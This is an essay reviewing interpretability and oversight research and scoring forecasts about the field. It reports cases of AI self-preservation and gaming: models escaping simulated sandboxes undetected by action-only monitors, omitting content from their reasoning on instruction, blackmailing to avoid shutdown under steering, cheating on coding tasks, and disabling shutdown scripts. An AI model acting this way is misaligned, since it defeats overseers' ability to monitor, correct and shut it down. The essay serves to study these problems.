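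Monitoring only a model's actions is not a good substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards off.

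Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. Recent models are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, but they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately degraded in different ways. It could strengthen a model's habit of showing its reasoning, but it seems less likely to help where a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. The 2025 argument was attractive because models had that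 need.

The 2025 warning came true within a year and a half. AISI considers oversight increasingly important because alignment is not solved and developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave. If models' written reasoning reveals less, overseers have a greater need for methods that read activations.

### Translating activations into words

In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation. To test the explanation, GPT-4 then used it alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, partly because one short phrase can't describe a polysemantic neuron well.

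A newer approach uses an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer ordinary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach from LatentQA, a 2024 method that researchers had tried only on narrow tasks.

Researchers usually train the oracle on conversations about activations, on yes-or-no classification tasks, and on predicting the words before or after a stretch of web text from that stretch's activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much data for it as they like.

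In one demonstration, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The researchers recorded its activations at the start of its reply, inserted them into the oracle's prompt, and asked the oracle about them. It named the model's goal and the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues also found that more varied training made oracles better at questions unlike anything in their training data. On four tasks where they could compare methods, the best oracles matched or beat earlier techniques that used a model's internals.

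An oracle's correct answer is hard to interpret because activations contain a good deal of information about the text the model has just read, so the oracle could reconstruct that text and answer as any reader would. For example, if the prompt describes a manager asking an assistant to hide a loss, an oracle that reports thoughts of deception may have recovered only the content of the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text that the model wrote itself, but says these changes would only partly solve the problems. Asking the oracle for a secret word is a better test, because the model learned the word during fine-tuning and the text doesn't contain it.

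Natural language autoencoders address the lack of a check differently. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction. A description that leaves out too much will therefore do badly, but an invented detail can survive if it does little harm to the reconstruction. The two models could also, in principle, develop a private code. Anthropic gave a similar warning about invented details when it used an activation-to-text tool on Mythos Preview.

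The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had described much of this problem in December 2021. It discussed training a "reporter" to answer questions using another model's knowledge. The main risk it identified was that the reporter would learn to give the answer a person would believe from the visible evidence, even when the other model had information showing that answer was wrong. An oracle that answers from reconstructed text has a closely related fault. Both the idea of training such a reporter and its main weakness were public a year before Nanda's list.

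Unlike the 2023 method, oracles can answer almost any question about a whole state of the model, but their answers do not come with a score. They are therefore good for suggesting what to look for, but an investigator needs another method to confirm those suggestions.

### What models can report about themselves

If one model can describe another's activations, a model may also be able to describe its own. An early sign of this came in 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. But a model can also repeat what people say about their own minds, so its self-descriptions are weak evidence on their own.

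*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers made a steering vector for a concept, such as writing in all capitals. They told the model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the all-capitals vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

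Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The commercial models produced no false alarms in 100 control trials. In the successful cases, the model reported the thought before the vector had affected its visible text, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

In another experiment, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they added a vector for bread to the activations before that reply, the model instead called the word intentional. This suggests that it was checking its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say the word.

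These results show a limited ability, which the researchers call "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Anything else the model said about its experience, such as that the thought felt unnatural, may have been invented. A 20 per cent success rate is far too low for an overseer to rely on a model's account of itself. But the two Opus models were the most capable tested and usually did best, so the ability may improve as models become more capable.

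Work on emotion has been more directly relevant to behaviour. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported directions in a Claude model's activations that correspond to emotion concepts, such as desperation. When they strengthened the desperation direction, the model became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, or to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. The directions influence the model's behaviour whether or not it feels anything. They are a kind of steering vector, and the surprise was mostly in which concepts affected behaviour.

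### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is the most ambitious work of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts a model could put into words if something prompted it to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on a much older one.

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. At its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations h of an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing:

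scores = W × norm(h)

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling. The method takes little compute and works quite well near the end of a network. In earlier layers it often produces nonsense, because the later layers also change how the model represents things.

The Jacobian lens first estimates what those later layers usually do. The researchers work out how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final activations, at the same token and at every later one. The answer is a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then compute:

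scores = W × norm(J × h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would make the model more likely to write, on average, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. If J is the identity, the result is the logit lens.

Suppose there is no rescaling and activations have only two numbers. In the last layer, the first number is the score for "the" and the second is the score for "spider". An earlier layer has the activation (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "the". But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

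*J-Space* (2026), an independent article with a small replication, shows the difference in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in the next three layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether models use the concepts the lens finds. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". When they swapped the model's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer fitting the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each.

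Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer. If the "ant" direction already contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

They also compared these directions with the rest of the model's representation of a concept. For 90 prompts, they made a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the lens directions indirectly.

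Some tasks don't depend on these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes and makes a small selection of information available to all of them. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

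Anthropic invited outside commentary on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but also pointed out important differences between the model and the brain. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely, and they objected in their first draft that nobody had shown this in the model. The model also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. In response, Anthropic ran further analyses and found that the later layers quickly settled on one interpretation in ambiguous cases, and that the 25 concepts amounted to about six coherent ideas. The largest remaining difference is that activity in the brain's workspace sustains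 itself through feedback, which is largely absent from the model.

The practical limits matter more for monitoring models. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The directions active at any moment account for at most about 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the lens can miss whatever the model isn't ready to put into words. Swapping one concept for another gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language. *J-Space* adds that a list containing "spider" looks convincing partly because we already know the intended answer, which is why the interventions matter more than the lists.

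The researchers acknowledge that the logit lens, a tool from 2020, already captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers. A good part of this discovery could therefore have been made with that tool, but earlier researchers had not asked what models can report, nor run the experiments to find out.

### AI agents as researchers

Nanda's list included automation, but its plans gave the language model one fixed job, as OpenAI's work on neurons did. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT built MAIA, an agent that chooses its own experiments to study image models. It forms a hypothesis about a neuron, generates or edits pictures to test it, measures the neuron's response and tries again. Its descriptions of neurons were about as good as those of human experts.

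AI agents have since moved from studying single neurons to investigating whole models, for example by searching them for planted flaws. AuditBench found that a tool that produces good evidence doesn't always help such an agent, so tool designers now have to consider agents as well as human users.

Hobbyists can also now use AI agents to run interpretability experiments. In a comment on *J-Space*, a reader described having Claude Code, a programming agent, read a small open model's activations through the Jacobian lens and revise the model's prompts and tools. After the reader gave the model a calculator, words such as "calculator" appeared in the lens while the model was deciding whether to use the tool. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how little labour such an experiment now takes.

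Checking the results is harder to automate, because a model may recall a well-known circuit instead of analysing it, and automated scores can be high even for features of random networks. If agents produce explanations much faster than before, the old problem of validating them becomes more pressing, and metrics on which a plausible guess can score well will let through more wrong explanations.

### Unforeseeable or merely unlisted?

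Whether an agenda can fairly be faulted for these omissions depends on its date. Olah and colleagues were studying image classifiers in 2020, and nobody could fairly expect them to plan for models that write pages of reasoning. By December 2022, however, the logit lens, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and Lanham's proposal had all appeared on forums that mechanistic researchers read. Nanda's list and the agendas of 2023 still left out most of these developments.

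Some of the gaps were excusable. Interpretability agendas usually start from a network's internals, and Lanham's proposal was attractive because it avoided studying them. Nanda was introducing newcomers to one kind of research. But a safety agenda that started from the need to know what a model is planning could have included both the study of internals and Lanham's approach.

Forerunners are also easy to overrate in hindsight. Lanham's post drew 23 comments, but many other ideas on the same forum received as much attention and led nowhere. The strongest reason to single out her post was that companies would soon train models to reason at length, but the results that convinced OpenAI of this came almost a year later, inside the company.

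The workspace finding is the best candidate for a real surprise. It built on older ideas, including global workspace theory from 1988 and the logit lens from 2020. But Gurnee and colleagues were looking for concepts that a model could report, and they did not expect the same concepts to play such a large part in its unspoken reasoning.

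## Forecasts with probabilities and dates

The agendas of 2017 to 2023 contain almost no forecasts that give a probability and a deadline. Such forecasts leave less room for argument than vague claims, because anyone can compare the stated probability with what had happened by the deadline. The few that bear on the agendas come from researchers' posts, an executive's essay and prediction markets.

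### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome. If pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for N forecasts is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving 90 per cent to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while giving it 60 per cent scores 0.36.

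The score also rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. One who exaggerates to 100 per cent can expect 0.3 × 1², or 0.30, which is worse.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared later that month. The predictions came too late to belong to the 2023 agendas, but they test Casper's 2023 thesis that the field would keep producing striking examples instead of competitive tools. He judged the results himself in *EIS XIII* (2024). The full wording is preserved in a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

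| Prediction, shortened | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
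| The autoencoder strips out abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Reconstruction errors reveal unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Researchers train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
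| Researchers make arbitrary edits that nobody hand-picked | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The ten squared errors add up to 0.2226, so Casper's Brier score is about 0.022, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. Someone who knew that exactly three of the ten would happen, but not which three, could have said 30 per cent each time and scored 0.21.

Much of this success came from the choice of questions. Casper pointed out in advance that researchers had already done the first three kinds of thing, and that none of them would show that autoencoders could compete with other techniques. Giving each of those three 90 per cent and everything else 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, which is better than Casper's score. Such a rule is easy to choose in hindsight, but it requires only the assumption that the next paper would resemble the previous ones, which was more or less Casper's thesis.

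He also scored the paper itself, adding 1 − p for each predicted event that happened and subtracting p for each that didn't. The first three events added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the other seven subtracted a total of exactly 1, for a score of −0.74. His probabilities implied 3.74 successes, and 3 occurred. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and he began to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

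The tally supports little of that. If the ten events were independent, Casper's probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen, so a shortfall of this size was quite likely even if those probabilities were exactly right. The result would also have reversed if he had counted the sixth prediction as fulfilled, with the tally at +0.26 and his Brier score at 0.072.

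A reader questioned one such ruling, asking whether the paper's steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good enough for the third prediction but not for the sixth or tenth. The researchers had not started from a fixed set of edits or compared their method with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. His answer was consistent with his original wording, which had asked for competitive results. Still, Casper wrote the predictions, assigned their probabilities and judged the outcomes himself.

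The ten events weren't independent. A team that wanted to beat baselines would have been more likely to attempt several of the last seven, so the list contains fewer than ten independent tests. All ten concern one paper, and Casper mentions that he had been wrong about mechanistic interpretability before.

The biggest limitation is that he was predicting what a team would publish. He thought Anthropic was interested in the ninth idea but not working on it, and he doubted that anyone there would try the tenth. If an idea was never tried, its absence from the paper doesn't show whether it would have worked. By his own account, the fourth and fifth would not have been interpretability. The list also had no entry for the paper's main result, that the method works on a large commercial model, so that result did not count in the tally. One reader defended Anthropic by arguing that outsiders could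 run many of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment.

Casper's predictions are therefore decent evidence about Anthropic's priorities in 2024 but weak evidence about what autoencoders can do. The head-to-head tests of 2025 are much better evidence about autoencoders' abilities, and the results mostly support him.

The Manifold question, meant to allow more time, was whether at least eight of the ten would happen publicly within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. It resolved "no" on 2 June 2025. Since the first three had already happened, a "yes" required at least five of the other seven, and the answer would have been "no" whether none or four of them had happened. Only 18 people traded. The question's creator presumed that the answer was no and gave people a short time to argue otherwise, so the resolution did not rest on a systematic search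 of the literature.

### Wentworth's shared paradigm

In *The Plan* (December 2021), the first of his yearly accounts of his research programme, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth forecast that the alignment field would go through a "phase transition" in about five years, or around December 2026. He thought researchers did not yet know which questions to ask or which tools to use, and he expected them to have a general roadmap and set of tools by then. He based the estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling, and he hedged it. At the least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it.

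A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he gave a 40 per cent chance that the field of alignment would converge, over the next one to two years, on "decoding the internal language of neural nets" as its main work. His evidence was that by early 2022 three theorists, himself included, had separately arrived at much the same problem of how a mind or a network divides the world into concepts. He thought interpretability researchers were approaching this problem through experiments, and that the quick feedback would soon lead them to his view of it. He also expected alignment proposals to rely less on complicated training schemes and more on reading and writing a network's concepts directly.

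The convergence did not happen by December 2024. Interpretability grew considerably in those two years, largely because of sparse autoencoders, but it did not become the field's main work. Much of alignment research still concerned training, testing and monitoring models from the outside. By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope of the shift, and he therefore lowered his estimate of the chance of a good outcome from AI to below 50 per cent.

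The 40 per cent forecast scores 0.16, which isn't bad, because Wentworth thought the convergence would probably not happen. It would have scored 0.36 if the convergence had happened. One forecast of 40 per cent is almost no evidence of a person's judgement, whichever way it turns out. It would take dozens of them to check whether about 40 per cent come true.

Wentworth's wording was loose enough that a defender could have called the hundreds of papers on sparse autoencoders an effort to decode a network's internal language. That dispute never took place, and Wentworth himself took a stricter view. In *The Plan* (2023) he complained that interpretability researchers kept choosing their own units of analysis, such as neurons, directions or parts of weight matrices, because these were simple to measure. He thought researchers see polysemantic neurons because they have chosen the wrong units.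 He wanted a theory that would identify the natural units and a precise account of what they represent in the world.

The five-year forecast has come due, and it did not come true. Betley (November 2026) argued in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the language researchers use to describe language models is probably inadequate and is holding back alignment science. A shared paradigm should have supplied that language. Byrnes (4 December 2026) described in *My AGI safety research* working on the same threat as in 2019, a future learning algorithm that resembles the brain's and is more powerful than language models. Two researchers don't represent a field, and most paradigms have dissenters. But Betley and Byrnes disagree with the mainstream, and with each other, about the basic object of study, which is hard to reconcile with a general roadmap.

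The hedge has done little better. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked mainly on what they call natural latents. Their usual example is a box of gas. Collisions quickly wipe out nearly all information about individual molecules, so any observer, human or machine, has to predict the gas from its energy, volume and number of particles. An observer can estimate the energy from many small regions of the gas, and this redundancy makes energy a natural concept. If the same holds for trees and people, very different minds should share many concepts, and it should be possible to translate between them.

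In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) called this theory perhaps the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but he was still looking for the next one. The theory identifies what information a concept must carry, but not how to represent that information or how to derive the laws that relate one concept to another. He knew even less about how networks store such concepts, and he thought most interpretability research had little bearing on that. The research programme has produced some results, but not yet the roadmap and toolset he described in 2021.

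In the 2021 post, Wentworth also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural concepts ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but he reported in his 2022 update that this "basically didn't happen". Two attempts on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had failed, although a more limited version worked quite well on a network that generates images. He still became slightly more optimistic overall, because progress had roughly kept up with his gut estimate and he had expected it to fall behind. In his own work, theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected and application slightly slower. He noted that this could mean the theory was becoming disconnected from reality, though he was not yet very worried. With hindsight, the missed deadline was an early sign of trouble for the five-year forecast, and a better guide to its outcome than his gut feeling about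 overall progress.

### Two open forecasts

Another Manifold question is whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will have transparency into any useful internal pattern in a language model that AI and cognitive science would not have recognised in 2006. The year 2006 is an arbitrary stand-in for the time before deep learning took off. The named judge is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI safety.

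Yudkowsky's question is whether anyone can explain part of what lets language models do things that no program could do in 2006. A clarification in January 2025 gave "being able to talk like a person" as an example. The question starts from a study in which researchers found where a language model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model could also give directions there from Berlin. Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because AI programs had stored facts of that kind long before 2006 and the study did not explain how the model worked out the directions. He also ruled out map coordinates, standard statistical methods such as nearest-neighbour search, and learning rules already known from biology.

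Nearly 800 people have traded on this question, and in early May 2026 they put the chance of "yes" at 26 per cent. Two months later, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, probably the most surprising interpretability result of the year. A strict judge could still decide that it doesn't justify a "yes", because the paper compares its finding to a theory of the brain from 1988, 18 years before the cut-off for what cognitive science already knew.

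Other candidates have similar problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, but planning is one of the oldest subjects in AI. Its two-path method of adding numbers may well have been new to everyone, but computers could add long before 2006, so the method explains none of the abilities Yudkowsky has in mind.

Sripada (2026) gives some support to the other side in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*. He argues that, until recently, cognitive science offered very few detailed mechanisms for open-ended language, flexible reasoning or creativity, and that language models are changing this. If he is right, almost any detailed account of how a model holds a conversation would be new by the standards of 2006. But the question requires someone to have decoded a specific pattern, so general progress towards such an account would not be enough.

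The question is open until the end of December. "No" looks more likely, partly because researchers have to describe a pattern in terms that others understand, and a sceptic can then usually find an older idea that it resembles. Since the answer depends on Yudkowsky's personal judgement, traders also have to predict how strictly he will treat such resemblances. The May price will score 0.07 if the answer is "no" and 0.55 if it is "yes".

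The other open forecast is a company's goal. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave no probability, and he didn't say how often a tool must succeed to be reliable or how anyone would count the problems it missed. The date is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

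Separately, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He meant a check-up with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. This bet has a later date than Anthropic's goal, so he could still be right if Anthropic missed the goal. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, such a check-up would probably arrive after the systems that most needed it, which is why he urged people to hurry.

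Anthropic will miss the goal if the deadline is the start of 2027. Researchers have used interpretability to find some serious problems in Anthropic's models, but in October METR still doubted that the company's methods as a whole would reveal a higher level of risk. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic could still meet the goal, but that would take much faster progress than in any year so far.

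### Why AI capabilities are easier to score

Forecasts about what AI systems can do usually name a test. On Manifold, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* includes questions on whether a model will reach 80 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and whether METR's estimate of the length of task that AI can complete will exceed 20 hours. Anyone can look up the answers to these, but another question there depends on whether its creator thinks that AI has become significantly better at using computers.

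The research organisation Epoch AI has reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had a professional or academic background in AI, though usually a short one, and they expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts on five benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
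| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These results are impressive, although OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised some of the starting scores and took FrontierMath to 24 per cent. The forecasters had a current score and a trend to extend, and they knew that companies compete to raise these scores.

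The forecasters did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is as easy to check as a test score, so a clear question doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though it did let the forecasters see how far off they were.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50 per cent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Three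 related questions are too few to fault the forecasters, but they do show how much harder forecasting becomes when the answer depends on a company's judgement, as most questions about safety do.

Interpretability also has numerical measures, but they are less closely tied to the field's goals. When a model solves a mathematics problem, it shows the ability being tested. But an autoencoder can reproduce most of a network's activity while missing most of the underlying features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. Forecasters could probably learn to predict reconstruction scores quite well without learning much about whether anyone understood the network. Tests with planted flaws are the exception, because the people running them know the right answer.

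### One claim, rewritten

Planted flaws make it possible to rewrite Olah's hope from 2019 that auditing tools would reliably catch problems in a finished model. As it stands, no result could settle it. A version for forecasters might read:

> Will auditors with access to the models' weights and activations identify at least 80 per cent of the flaws hidden in 50 or more language models, in a public test completed by 31 December 2028? The auditors must not wrongly report flaws in more than 10 per cent of unmodified models. They must also find at least 10 percentage points more of the hidden flaws than equally skilled auditors who spend the same time using only the models' outputs. An outside organisation must choose the flaws and keep them secret until the auditors have answered. The question is void if nobody runs such a test.

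The thresholds are arbitrary, but each condition fixes a weakness in the original claim. Without the limit on false alarms, auditors could succeed by reporting every flaw they could think of. The comparison with the second group shows whether auditors succeeded because they had access to the model's internals, which the 2025 auditing game did not show. Secrecy keeps the auditors from looking only for the kinds of flaw that their tools find easily. If a missing test counted as "no", the question would partly measure whether anyone had run one, which was the problem with Casper's list.

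Such a test is feasible, since AuditBench already has 56 models with planted behaviours. Its results suggest that the comparison would be the hardest condition to meet, because the benchmark's automated investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs.

The rewritten question is narrower than Olah's hope. A "yes" would not prove that auditors can catch flaws that arise by accident, because planted flaws may be easier to find. The test would also have to use recent models, and its organisers would need to vary how they planted the flaws, or the auditors might learn to recognise the traces of one training method. A "no" would be easier to interpret, because if auditors can't find planted flaws, there is little reason to think they can reliably find accidental ones.

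## What researchers concluded about choosing research problems

A test with planted flaws can show whether a tool works, but someone has to decide years earlier whether to build the tool. That decision depends on research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems are worth working on. Since 2025, several leading researchers have publicly assessed their field's taste. Their accounts are testimony, and most of these researchers were defending work they had done or planned to do.

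### DeepMind changes direction

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would work on problems that directly affect whether very capable AI turns out well, using whatever methods suited each problem. The results of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, had disappointed the team. It also saw better opportunities elsewhere, because models had begun to cheat on tasks and behave differently in tests, which researchers could now study directly.

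The most valuable part of the announcement is the team's criticism of its own work in 2024. The team spent much of that year on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but it seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant for the method's usefulness. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. It learned far more by trying to use them, for example to detect harmful requests, where they performed worse than linear probes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda called the earlier measures "pretty mediocre metrics" that at least gave his team a number to improve.

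The team now starts from a "North Star", its term for an intermediate goal on the way to safe AI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task, which stands in for that goal and can be measured on today's models. For example, the researchers might take a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, and suppress that recognition. They must also check that their intervention isn't causing the bad behaviour itself. A proxy task is worth using only if success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. *Balancing rigor and utility* broadly endorses the new direction but raises the concern that proxy tasks may diverge from the goal in this way.

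Another rule is to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. But its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

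The DeepMind team still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to limit it to two weeks. Researchers begin in a setting that is likely to matter, such as a deployed model that has done something worrying, and follow their curiosity. They then look for a task that tests what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period once. Two researchers supervised by the team were using autoencoders to study why models invent facts, and found features that were active when a model recognised a name. They later tested these features by steering with them. This could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know when it could have answered correctly.

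The team does not consider toy models or GPT-2 small promising settings for exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It now expects a stronger justification for projects that use them. By that standard, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Wang and colleagues' work tracing a circuit, and much of Nanda's own 2022 list would also need a stronger justification.

### How soon should research pay off?

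The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that could help within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Richard Ngo, who is developing a theory of how agents form coalitions, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this way of reasoning "itself steers people away from making important scientific contributions". He argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would do for the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo considered the new programme more principled than much other safety work, but he wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

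Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for shaping its views, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental steps. Another reader pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven the AI progress that made safety research necessary. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they expect the field to do too much basic science relative to its value, because researchers enjoy it. They therefore think the next person to join should probably do something more practical.

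David Bau, who runs an academic laboratory, also defended curiosity that month, when a workshop asked for his opinion. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen had found a very useful application for glass in spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a better telescope and showed the city's senators ships that were still hours away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth moved, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is about curiosity directed at a major open question, which the DeepMind team also encourages. Famous examples are also a weak guide because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

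Judging by two cases from interpretability, regular checks do less harm to basic research than asking what it will be good for before it starts. The logit lens of 2020 came from a blogger's curiosity about GPT-2, and six years later Anthropic built the Jacobian lens on the same idea. Requiring a predicted benefit might have prevented that work, but a two-week limit probably wouldn't have, since the original experiment was simple. Wentworth, on the other hand, missed his 2022 deadline for extracting natural concepts and was still looking for the next step three years later. An early check against a task would at least have made him decide deliberately whether to continue.

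### Can tasks measure understanding?

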